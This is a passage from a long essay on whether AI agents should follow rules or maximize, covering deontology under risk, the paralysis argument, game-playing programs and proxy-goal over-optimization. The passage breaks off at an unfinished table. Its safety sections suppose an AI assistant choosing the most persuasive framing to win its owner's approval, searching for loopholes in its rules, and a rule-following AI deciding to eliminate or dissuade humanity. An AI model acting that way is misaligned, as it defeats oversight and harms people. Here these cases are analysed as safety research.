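If Hare is right, an agent should rely on rules less as its foresight improves. The forum post *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism* quotes similar advice from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people should go three-quarters of the way from deontology to utilitarianism and stay there "at least until you have become a god". The post adds that a superintelligent AI would be closer to a god than people are.

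Many philosophers think rules are more than aids for limited minds. Bernard Williams objected that Hare's theory treats ordinary moral reactions as "merely superficial, provisional, and instrumental". People who refuse to betray a friend don't usually think of their loyalty as a useful approximation to a calculation about everyone's preferences. Williams also doubted that people could take up the archangel's position even to the limited extent Hare expected. Star agrees that Hare fails to explain ordinary moral judgments, and argues that people already know some of them without any philosophy, such as that it is always wrong to torture someone merely for fun.

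Elizabeth Anscombe, an absolutist, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. An archangel might foresee that punishing an innocent man would prevent a deadly riot, but on Anscombe's view it would still have to let him go. Its foresight would help it follow the rule, because it would always know who was innocent.

A case by the philosopher Philippa Foot also suggests that the reasons for following rules don't depend on ignorance of the consequences. You are driving to rescue five people from the rising tide, and the only way to reach them in time is along a narrow path, where you would run over a walker who can't get out of the way. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) reports that most people think it would be wrong to drive on. You already know that one person will die if you drive on and five if you don't, so an agent with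 perfect foresight would know nothing relevant that you don't.

Few modern deontologists are absolutists, though. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a popular alternative, moderate deontology, under which it may be acceptable to kill one person to save a million but not to save five. An agent with a moderate constraint needs good forecasts to know whether the stakes are high enough to override the constraint.

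### Absolute rules and small risks

Absolute rules are hard to apply when an agent knows that an act might break one but isn't sure. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to treat an act that has a probability p of breaking an absolute rule:

1. Forbid the act if p is above 0.
2. Forbid the act only if p is 1.
3. Forbid the act if p is above some threshold t, and otherwise allow it if the consequences are good enough.

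A rule against breaking promises forbids almost everything if it rules out any action that might break one, because there is always a tiny chance that you once promised not to do something and have forgotten. The rule is useless if it rules out only actions that are certain to break a promise, because almost nothing is completely certain.

The third gives conflicting answers when an agent makes several choices. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting them. Under your moral theory, you should shoot deliberate killers but never innocent people, and you don't know whether the skiers realize what they're doing.

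Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot each skier considered alone, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. If each shot counts separately instead, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that hits both.

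Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. If each conviction has a 1% chance of being mistaken, 1,000 convictions will include about ten innocent people, and almost certainly at least one. Huemer argues that Anscombe's rule therefore threatens to forbid any meaningful system of criminal justice.

Knowing more can also make an agent with a threshold worse off. Suppose a flood will kill 1,000 people in a town unless you open a gate and let the water into a valley. There is a 0.8% chance that someone is camping in the valley, and your threshold for the risk of killing an innocent person is 1%, so you may open the gate.

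Before you do, you can find out for free whether there's a tent in the valley. Half the time there is one, but most tents are abandoned, and only 1.6% have someone inside. If you see a tent, the risk is above your threshold, so you have to leave the gate closed. These are the average numbers of deaths:

| What you find out first | Deaths in the valley | Deaths in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008 | 0 |
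| Whether there is a tent | 0 | 500 |
| Whether there is a camper | 0 | 8 |

You would therefore prefer not to look for a tent, much like Wakker's agents, who turn down free information. An agent that only minimized deaths would open the gate in every case.

Better foresight can also help here. Learning about the tent is so harmful because it leaves you with a small risk that you can't ignore. If you find out for certain whether anyone is camping there, you keep the gate closed only in the rare cases where opening it would kill someone. Following the rule still leads to eight deaths on average, but any absolutist accepts that.

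### Replies to the problem of risk

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. You may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 10% chance of being an innocent victim. But the difficulty returns if several of your acts each put the same person at risk. Huemer adds that, under this version with a threshold of 1%, it is better to expose 1,000 people to a risk of 0.9% each, which kills nine on average, than to expose one person to a risk of 1.1%.

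Another reply uses the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that an agent intends as worse than harm it only foresees. If the absolute rule covers only intended harm, an agent may be able to obey it with certainty, since it knows its own intentions. For example, a pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but knows that killing them isn't the aim. Huemer replies that people might have unconscious intentions, though the rule could be limited to conscious ones. Even then, it would be unclear what to do about the skiers, because you intend to shoot them and don't know whether they're innocent.

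A third approach builds the constraint into a utility function. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An agent with this function will never knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but it will accept up to a 10% risk of killing one if enough lives are at stake.

Suppose saving the town is worth 90 on this scale. If you know nothing, opening the gate is worth 90 − 0.008 × 1,000 = 82. If you see a tent, it's worth 90 − 0.016 × 1,000 = 74, so you still open it, and looking for the tent does no harm. If you can learn whether there's a camper, your expected utility rises to about 89. This agent maximizes expected utility, so Good's theorem applies, even though the agent follows an absolute rule whenever it's certain of the facts.

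The solution makes the agent extremely averse to risk when the value of the lives saved is already close to 100, because saving more then counts for almost nothing. Some deontologists also reject the whole approach because someone who recklessly endangers you may have wronged you even if you escape unhurt. If so, the utility of that outcome would depend on how likely the other outcomes were, which expected utility theory doesn't allow.

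### The paralysis argument

Even constraints that aren't absolute may become very demanding for an agent that thinks far enough ahead. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that the usual deontological principles imply that such an agent should do as little as possible.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket. You delay other drivers slightly, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so your trip has a real chance of changing who is born. Those people will affect others in turn. A typical American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. We can expect that over the centuries your trip will lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent about as many.

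For a consequentialist, these effects roughly cancel out. But most deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. Suppose your trip causes 100 early deaths and prevents 100, and that each death you cause counts twice as much as a death you allow or a life you save. The trip scores −200 + 100 = −100. If you stay at home, other people will die or be saved, but you merely allow this. Even if there are also 100 of each, staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0, and the benefit of a carton of milk is too small to make up the difference.

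MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket with rolling magic dice that earn you $1 and, with about equal probability, either save a life or kill someone. Most deontologists would refuse to roll them. Someone who considers only the next few hours can make the drive without worrying, but once they realize what follows from it, they seem to be rolling the dice.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that people should sit still all day as absurd, and they treat it as a reason to doubt the principles behind it. They also discuss several ways to avoid the conclusion.

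One option is to ignore consequences that no conscientious person could foresee, as the philosopher James Lenman suggests. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it's hard to say which consequences those are. If they are the ones below some fixed probability, and a button's chance of killing one person is below it, you could also ignore the same chance of killing a million.

You can do harm even through other people's choices or a long, complicated chain of events. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator shares responsibility for the killings. And if you press a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that someone in the front row will end up dead, you have killed that person, even if the machine has millions of parts and nobody knows how it works.

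It's also uncertain whether sitting still would count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen think that such cases are unusual and that, if the argument doesn't require sitting still, it probably requires something almost as unpleasant.

### Would knowing more end the paralysis?

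Some replies depend on how little the agent can foresee. As far as you can tell beforehand, driving to the supermarket doesn't make any particular person more likely to suffer harm. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that in such cases, doing harm is no worse than allowing it. D'Alessandro thinks this is the right answer.

MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected a related reply. They imagine a town that could buy an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. They think buying it would still be wrong.

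If Unruh is right, it is permissible for people to go shopping, but it might not be for an agent with far better foresight. Suppose the agent could predict that leaving at three o'clock would lead to a particular child's death in 40 years. Leaving at three would then raise that child's risk of death, and the constraint would apply at full strength. The agent could look for a less harmful departure time. But if every trip has as many distant effects as MacAskill and Mogensen think, it might not find one that harms nobody.

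The doctrine of double effect offers a reply that doesn't depend on ignorance, since a driver who clearly foresees the distant deaths still doesn't intend them. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. It also questions the reply, because most deontologists want to forbid driving over one person on the way to rescuing five, although that death would be a side effect too. The post suggests that people's intuitions about constraints probably depend mostly on how noticeable a harm is, so that a victim you can see counts for much more than an unknown person in the distant future. If so, an agent that could picture distant victims as vividly as nearby ones would feel more constrained than people do.

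MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. Their argument compares a small benefit now with enormous effects later, so it doesn't apply to actions that aim to improve the distant future, such as work to prevent a catastrophic pandemic. You can escape paralysis by devoting your life to this kind of work, though they admit that this is extraordinarily demanding. On this view, better foresight helps a rule-follower a great deal by letting it find more actions whose long-term benefits are large enough to justify them.

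### Rules for artificial agents

Designers of AI systems have reason to be interested in constraints, because a rule against harming people seems safer than a goal that might justify harming them. D'Alessandro argues that deontology doesn't make a powerful system safe, though he calls it an especially promising candidate for an AI system's moral principles.

His main example starts from the same principle about harms and benefits. Anyone who is born will suffer some pain and enjoy some pleasure. If harms count for much more than benefits, having a child is wrong unless the pleasures greatly exceed the pains, and an AI system might conclude that they usually don't. A shortsighted system would refuse to help anyone have children. One with more foresight might predict that people will later use it to settle other galaxies and create 10²³ new people. If it interprets its rule as "minimize the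 number of wrongs I commit over my lifetime", it might decide to get rid of everyone alive to avoid committing far more wrongs later.

Many deontologists would not interpret the rule that way, because they think you must not commit a wrong now even to prevent yourself from committing more later. D'Alessandro replies that an AI system that followed their version of the rule could still try to persuade people to stop having children. A person who found that their moral theory recommended human extinction would probably start to doubt the theory, but he thinks we can't count on an AI system to do the same.

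He also does not think designers can solve the problem just by adding absolute safety rules, since these raise the same questions about risk. For example, if the rules used a probability threshold and a system had to choose between causing 1,000 deaths and causing human extinction, the rules might forbid both and give it no reason to prefer the first.

### Loopholes and the spirit of a rule

Suppose an AI assistant must ask its owner's permission before making any large purchase. Its goal is to complete its tasks, and it can predict its owner's answers very well. It considers 1,000 ways to ask and chooses the one most likely to win approval. If the owner would approve a plan 5% of the time after a neutral description but 95% of the time after the most persuasive one, the rule no longer protects the owner, even though the assistant always follows it.

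This worry has led some people who think about AI safety to conclude that an agent with goals will always find a way around its rules. On that view, a rule is either simple enough to get around or so sophisticated that it amounts to a goal, with all the dangers of maximizing. Others think there is a middle way, in which the agent also uses its intelligence to interpret the rule and checks whether each new plan violates the rule's spirit. Predicting the owner's reactions would then help the assistant follow the rule, because it could work out which descriptions would mislead or pressure the owner and avoid them.

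The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, defends this possibility. He calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action, especially long after. Other preferences can also concern what happens along the way. People often imagine these as rules that an AI system "grudgingly follows, while searching for loopholes", but Byrnes thinks this confuses two issues. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a non-consequentialist preference, and may put all their intelligence and creativity into it. (Whether a very intelligent agent would keep such preferences is a separate question.)

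In the comments on Byrnes's essay, a reader objects that even an enthusiastic rule-follower will in effect search for loopholes. If it has other goals, it will look for unusual ways to achieve all of them without breaking the rule, and it will see these as clever solutions rather than loopholes. The reader compares a pure rule to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust but needs the insects moved can ask another person to do it, or build a machine. The reader argues that people don't treat their objection to murder this way, because they also care about the suffering and death that murder causes.

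Another commenter thinks disgust is the wrong comparison, because people with real integrity don't look for loopholes in their honesty, and if they built an AI system to work for you, they would try to make it honest too. Byrnes likewise suggests that people have an intuitive sense of responsibility that covers indirect acts. For example, if you build a robot to murder your friend, you have been a bad friend even though you didn't kill them yourself.

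The first reader accepts that an agent like this wouldn't exploit loopholes, but doubts that anyone knows how to build one that would keep its integrity if it became much more intelligent. This reader also thinks that being a good friend is largely a matter of caring about results, such as whether the friend ends up better off. Similarly, people who follow the spirit of a rule often do so by asking what the rule is for. Hare would call this the critical level of thinking. Foresight helps an agent that follows rules this way partly because the agent is reasoning about consequences.

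It can also be hard to say what the spirit of a rule requires. If an assistant is persuasive enough to get any answer it likes from its owner, it's unclear what deferring to the owner would mean. Even if the assistant gives a neutral description, it chooses that description knowing how the owner will answer. D'Alessandro raises the same difficulty about moral rules against manipulation. An AI system might never lie or threaten anyone, and still persuade people so effectively that nobody could say where honest argument ended and manipulation began.

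In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules with a narrower purpose. He thinks the safety of AI systems will depend largely on their rejecting certain actions, such as seizing power, and less on their wanting the same long-term future as people. Such a system's concepts can differ somewhat from human ones, as long as they rule out the dangerous actions it actually gets a chance to take. He compares this to image recognition programs, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

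Carlsmith acknowledges that this doesn't remove the worry about the "nearest unblocked strategy". An agent with long-term goals may find a plan that does nearly the same thing as the forbidden one but that its rules happen to allow. Wider search makes this more likely. Suppose an agent mistakenly approves one dishonest plan for every 10,000 plans it considers. If it considers ten plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that it approves a dishonest one. If it considers a million, it will approve about 100, and if dishonest plans tend to serve its other goals better, it will probably choose one of them. A more intelligent agent may also understand honesty better and make fewer such mistakes. But to expect as few mistakes among a million plans as among the original ten, it would have to reduce its error rate to one in a billion.

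## Do fixed procedures fall behind as computing power grows?

Defenders and critics of non-maximizing procedures disagree mainly about what happens as computing power grows, what happens when the goal is slightly wrong, and whether a very capable non-maximizer would stay one. The best evidence on the first point comes from game-playing programs, because researchers can measure both how much computing a program uses and how well it plays.

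### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep repeating a mistake. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method, either search or learning, overtakes the program by using far more computing.

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that people don't play by brute force. He thinks the same happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, which turned out to be irrelevant once programs could search well at scale. Go programs also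 learned by playing against themselves, which is another way to turn computing power into skill.

Suppose one chess program relies on expert knowledge and gains nothing from faster hardware. A second program relies on search, starts 200 rating points behind, and gains 50 points each time computers double in speed. If speed doubles every two years, the second program catches up after eight years. After 16 years it is 200 points ahead and scores about 76% of the points in games against the first.

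Sutton's history supports the idea that fixed procedures can improve only up to a limit, but it doesn't show whether maximizing is what removes that limit. The winning chess programs picked the move with the highest score and also got better with more computing, so either feature could explain their success.

Sutton does not see large language models as a triumph of the bitter lesson, even though their first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a huge amount of computing. In this stage, developers train the models to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, he objects that these models get their knowledge when they are designed instead of discovering it, and he wants agents that keep learning and can plan. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he has called large-scale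 pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence.

Others think Sutton goes too far. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host takes Sutton's main point to be that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get, and replies that they might still be a foundation for agents that can. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* agrees with Sutton about the direction of progress but doubts that scaling alone will lead to superintelligence. It cites work by the economist Joshua Gans on why users keep running into errors where they most need help.

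Developers now train leading language models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the models no longer learn only by imitation. Sutton's criticism therefore applies mainly to pretraining.

### Regret matching

A simple rule that does not maximize can benefit from more computing power without leveling off early, so maximizing is not necessary for making good use of computing. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), is a clear example. In its simplest version, you play each action with a probability proportional to how much better you would have done so far by always playing it.

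Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the rule with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. Suppose you play rock and your opponent plays paper, so you lose $1. Paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, and scissors would have won, which is $2 better. These differences are your regrets. You therefore play paper next with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Say you happen to play scissors, and your opponent plays rock:

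| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from the first game | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret from the second game | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of playing it next | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In general, if R(a) is the total regret for action a, then

chance of playing a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0),

where the sum is over all actions b. If no action has a positive regret, you choose at random.

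An agent that took the action with the best record would now play paper for certain. An opponent who knew this would play scissors, and could win every later game the same way. Regret matching gives some probability to every action that looks better than what the agent has been doing, so the opponent can't be sure what comes next. Hart and Mas-Colell call this a "better-reply" rule, as opposed to a "best-reply" rule. A maximizer that could predict the opponent's next move would do better than either kind of rule.

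The rule has a strong guarantee. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), show that after T games your average regret is at most

(range of payoffs) × √(number of actions) / √T.

For rock-paper-scissors this is 2√3/√T, or about 3.5/√T. Whatever your opponent did, at least one of the three actions, played every game, would have broken even or better. After 10,000 games, your expected loss is therefore at most 3.5 cents a game, even against someone who knows how you choose but not what you will draw next. After a million games, the limit is about a third of a cent.

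A computer can play these games against itself. If two players with opposed interests both use regret matching, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each action a third of the time. The result applies to the averages because the probabilities vary widely from game to game. After 480,000 games, the formula guarantees that neither player could gain more than a cent per game by switching from these average strategies. Halving that limit takes at most four times as many games.

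### From rock-paper-scissors to poker

Poker is harder because players make many decisions in a row and can't see each other's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues gave each player a separate set of regrets for every situation the player can distinguish by their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. The regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by always taking it in that situation, weighted by how often the cards and the opponent's play would allow the situation to arise. They proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets in all these situations. A player can therefore apply the simple rule separately in each situation, a method called counterfactual regret minimization.

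They applied it to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has nearly 10¹⁸ possible states. To make the game small enough, they sorted similar hands into ten groups in each round of betting, which left about 1.6 × 10¹² states. They then measured how much a perfect opponent could win from the resulting strategy in this simplified game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale.

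After 200 million rounds of self-play, which took less than two days on four processors, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and a perfect opponent could win less than 13 against it. After two billion rounds, a perfect opponent could win 2.2. The rule for choosing actions had not changed, and the improvement came entirely from more computing.

But the groups of hands were built-in human knowledge, and they limited how well the program could play. It played all the hands in a group the same way, no matter how long it trained. To get past this limit, the researchers had to divide the hands more finely, which takes more memory and computing.

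Computers soon provided both. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) reports that a faster version of the method essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015. In 2017, programs using forms of the method beat professional players at the no-limit game, where players can bet any amount. One of them, Libratus, decisively beat four of the best players in the world. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), regret matching remains the usual rule inside the method because it is simple and has no settings to adjust.

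In rock-paper-scissors, the finished equilibrium strategy breaks even against every opponent, and more computing only brings it closer to doing so exactly. Suppose your opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two actions 30% each. Always playing paper would earn you 10 cents a game on average, but the equilibrium strategy earns nothing. If you instead keep using regret matching against this opponent, you gradually learn to play paper and your average earnings rise.

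### Chess without search

An imitator learns to do what some teacher would do. It doesn't have to compare the consequences of different actions, so one might expect more computing power to eventually stop improving its decisions.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks on the evaluations of Stockfish, a top chess program that searches many moves ahead. The networks did no search. One version copied the move Stockfish ranked highest. Another predicted the chance of winning after each legal move and played the move with the highest prediction. A third predicted the chance of winning from each position and played the move that left the opponent with the lowest predicted chance. The last two maximize, although they look only one move ahead.

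| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's favorite move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The ratings are relative to the copier, and the puzzle scores come from networks trained on the same number of games. Each game gives the first version about 30 times as many examples, because each position has about 30 legal moves. But even with equal numbers of examples, the two maximizers were over 250 points stronger than the copier, so they would score about 81% against it.

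The copier had less to learn from, so this result is weaker evidence for maximizing than it appears. Suppose the best move in a position wins 61% of the time, the second-best 60%, and a third only 5%. The copier learns only that the first move is correct, while a network that learns values also learns that the second is nearly as good and the third is far worse. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the gap would largely close if the copier were trained on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves.

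They also report ratings for two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against themselves. Each has one network that suggests moves and another that estimates values, and each can play with or without search:

| How the program chooses | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero | Leela's time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the suggested move | 1777 | 2292 | 4 ms |
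| Picks the highest value, one move ahead | 1992 | 2418 | 117 ms |
| Searches, with 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 | 116 ms |

Leela plays better when it picks the move with the highest value than when it follows the suggested move, but this takes much longer. Search adds another 440 points and takes no longer than checking the value of every move, which the researchers did one at a time. On a computer ten times as fast, the first two methods would choose the same moves sooner, while search could run 4,000 simulations in the same time instead of 400. So a maximizer with a fixed predictor and no search can't use a faster computer to choose better moves either.

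More computing during training does improve these networks, up to a point. When Ruoss and colleagues increased the size of their network from 9 million to 136 million adjustable numbers, its rating rose from 2025 to 2259. Doubling the size again added only 40 points. Stockfish, the program the network was trained to imitate, was rated 2711, and the researchers thought this kind of training was unlikely to make a network much stronger than the program it imitates.

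A network without search also can't use more computation when a position is unfamiliar. The smallest network was rated 2054 in online games against other programs, but only 1539 when games began with the pieces in a shuffled order.

The strength of these programs by human standards is less certain. The largest network had a grandmaster-level online rating of 2895 in fast games against people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) makes a similar claim for a newer Leela network. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that online ratings are well above those from ordinary tournaments, and that nobody has tested such networks in long games. They prefer to call the networks masters rather than grandmasters.

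### Imitators that outplay their teachers

A perfect copy of one player can't be better than that player. But most imitators learn from many players, and this can make them better than any one of their teachers.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in online chess games. They let each network see only games by players rated below a certain level:

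| Highest-rated players in the training data | Network's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its teachers |

The first two networks outplayed everyone they had learned from, but only when the researchers set the "temperature" close to zero, which makes a network play its most probable move almost every time. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move about as often as those people did.

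Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. A network trained to play each move as often as the players do finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays their most common move finds it every time. The second network's choice amounts to a vote among the players, which the best move wins because each mistake gets only 10%.

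Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting an exact copy can't beat its best teacher. If three teachers score 40%, 50% and 60%, and each is equally likely to have supplied any example, the copy scores the average, 50%. Voting, or following the most common move, can do better, but it can't correct mistakes that most teachers share. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a network that follows the most common move makes it every time. This may be why the third network didn't surpass its teachers. Stronger players choose more similar moves, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. Zhang and colleagues add that their results don't show that imitators can find solutions no human expert could devise.

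Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on a small language model. They invented a large set of facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom got about 20% of the facts right and made different mistakes about the rest. They then trained the model on text by these experts. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but only about as often as a single expert when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

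They describe two other ways for an imitator to do better than its teachers. One is that people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of cooking questions, and a cook is the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, an exact imitator of their combined text is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time on both subjects. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply, because the teachers are no longer equally likely to supply each example.

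The other way is to combine facts when no single teacher knows them all. If one expert knows which town a composer was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model that has learned from both may be able to name the composer's country of birth.

All three let a model learn more from what its teachers wrote, and computing power helps it do so. But once it has learned everything the text supports, it needs either new text or a way to find things out for itself.

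### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning provides such a way, because the agent learns from the results of its own actions. Miłosz and colleagues applied it to a strong Leela chess network that had been trained to imitate a search program by matching how often the program examined each move. That target is slightly wrong for a network that plays without search, and the positions in the network's own games also differ from those in its training data.

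The researchers had the network play against itself for 2,000 training steps, with 1,024 moves in each. They also penalized it for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising. In one version, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of forced checkmates in four moves, up from 77%. Its rating rose by about 12 points, give or take 8.

Most of the newly solved puzzles had been near misses. In 71% of the original network's failures, the correct move was its second choice, and a little practice could move it into first place. But the training recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

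This happens partly because such an agent gets a reward only for moves it actually tries, so it can't learn that a move is good if it never plays it. The network played about two million moves, spread over a huge number of positions. If it would choose a brilliant move only once in 10,000 tries, it would almost certainly never see what the move leads to. Similarly, more computing couldn't help the commuter in Ortega and Braun's model if the commuter never considered cycling.

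The small gains don't show that reinforcement learning can't produce larger ones, because the training was short and started from a network that was already very strong. AlphaZero learned the whole game from self-play with search, without any human games.

The chess results may not apply to language models, which face much more varied problems and often have no clear score. But the same difficulty arises, and Miłosz and colleagues note that researchers who train language models also worry about which possibilities their models explore. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times, and training can make those successes more common. If it succeeds only once in a billion attempts, it will probably have nothing to learn from. More computing power allows more attempts, so it extends the range of problems on which reinforcement learning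 can improve an imitator.

### Does maximizing matter, or improving?

These programs differ both in whether they maximize and in whether more computing improves them:

| | More computing doesn't help | More computing helps |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest estimated value | A finished value network, looking one move ahead | Chess programs that search |
| Doesn't | A finished imitator | Regret matching in self-play |

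Maximizing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for benefiting from more computing. It matters more whether some part of the procedure improves with more computing, such as the depth of a search, the accuracy of a predictor or a record of regrets. Likewise, among Russell and Subramanian's agents, a faster machine helped only the one that could switch to a better program.

Enough computing power won't make every procedure do well. Regret matching works because it keeps comparing what the agent scored with what it could have scored. It steadily moves toward options that score higher, though it doesn't always take the one that looks best. Games are also an unusually easy setting, because the rules are exact, the score is clear, and a program can practice as much as needed.

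Each of these comparisons changes something besides the decision rule. Ruoss and colleagues' copier had less information than its rivals, and Leela's three methods use different amounts of computing. A better experiment would start three agents from the same network and let each keep learning from its own games. One would maximize estimated value, one would use regret matching, and one would satisfice with a fixed target. Each would run with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times a baseline amount of computing.

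If the gains from more computing power depend on maximizing, the first agent's lead over the other two should grow with each tenfold increase. If improving estimates are enough, all three should gain about equally.

Chess would be a poor choice for this experiment because it has only three results. With perfect forecasts, every move is known to lead to a win, draw or loss, so an agent that accepts any move with at least a 60% chance of winning would always choose a winning move if there was one. The agent might still take a long time to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues' program had this problem because it rated several winning moves equally and sometimes switched between plans.

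Poker would be a better test because a player can win a little or a lot. The results so far suggest that the regret-matching agent would keep up with the maximizer, while the agent with a fixed target would stop improving once it could reliably win that amount. That would suggest that the limit comes from the fixed target, and that an agent can avoid it without maximizing.

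## Does greater capability help a maximizer whose goal is slightly wrong?

In most of the comparisons so far, the maximizer had the right goal, so any limit on how well another procedure could do counted in the maximizer's favor. If the goal is only a proxy for the right one, an agent that stops short of the highest-scoring option may lose very little and may even do better.

### A small error that search can find

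*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Before any optimization, the base model produces them with these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable in ordinary use. It correctly ranks A above B, and C hardly ever comes up.

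A common way to optimize answers is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger N means a wider search. In this example, the average true quality of the returned answer is:

| N | 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The first few draws help because they usually replace B with A. With more draws, C is likely to turn up, and the maximizer picks C whenever it appears. With 19 or more draws, the result is worse than a single random answer.

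A quantilizer with q = 0.51 would return A 96% of the time and average 0.88, which beats best-of-N at any N. But with q = 0.02 it would always return C, so a quantilizer can also over-optimize if q is too small.

### When a flawed goal leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask when a flawed goal would lead a very capable agent to disaster. In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy goal that scores every possible outcome. The agent learns the exact probability of each outcome under each course of action, then takes the course with the highest expected proxy score.

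Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second knows the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary goal. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest on that goal, and nearly all such arrangements would be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold somewhere between the two agents' performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

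Their main theorem is that a maximizer can stay above the threshold only if its proxy goal carries at least this much information about the true goal:

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The outcome used is whichever one is easiest to bring about. D is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome.

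A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. To be sure of a safe result, the designer has to identify a safe outcome in every group. Each takes about 10 bits, so the goal has to carry about 10 million bits. If the designer accepts some risk, the theorem gives these minimums:

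| Chance of a safe outcome | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
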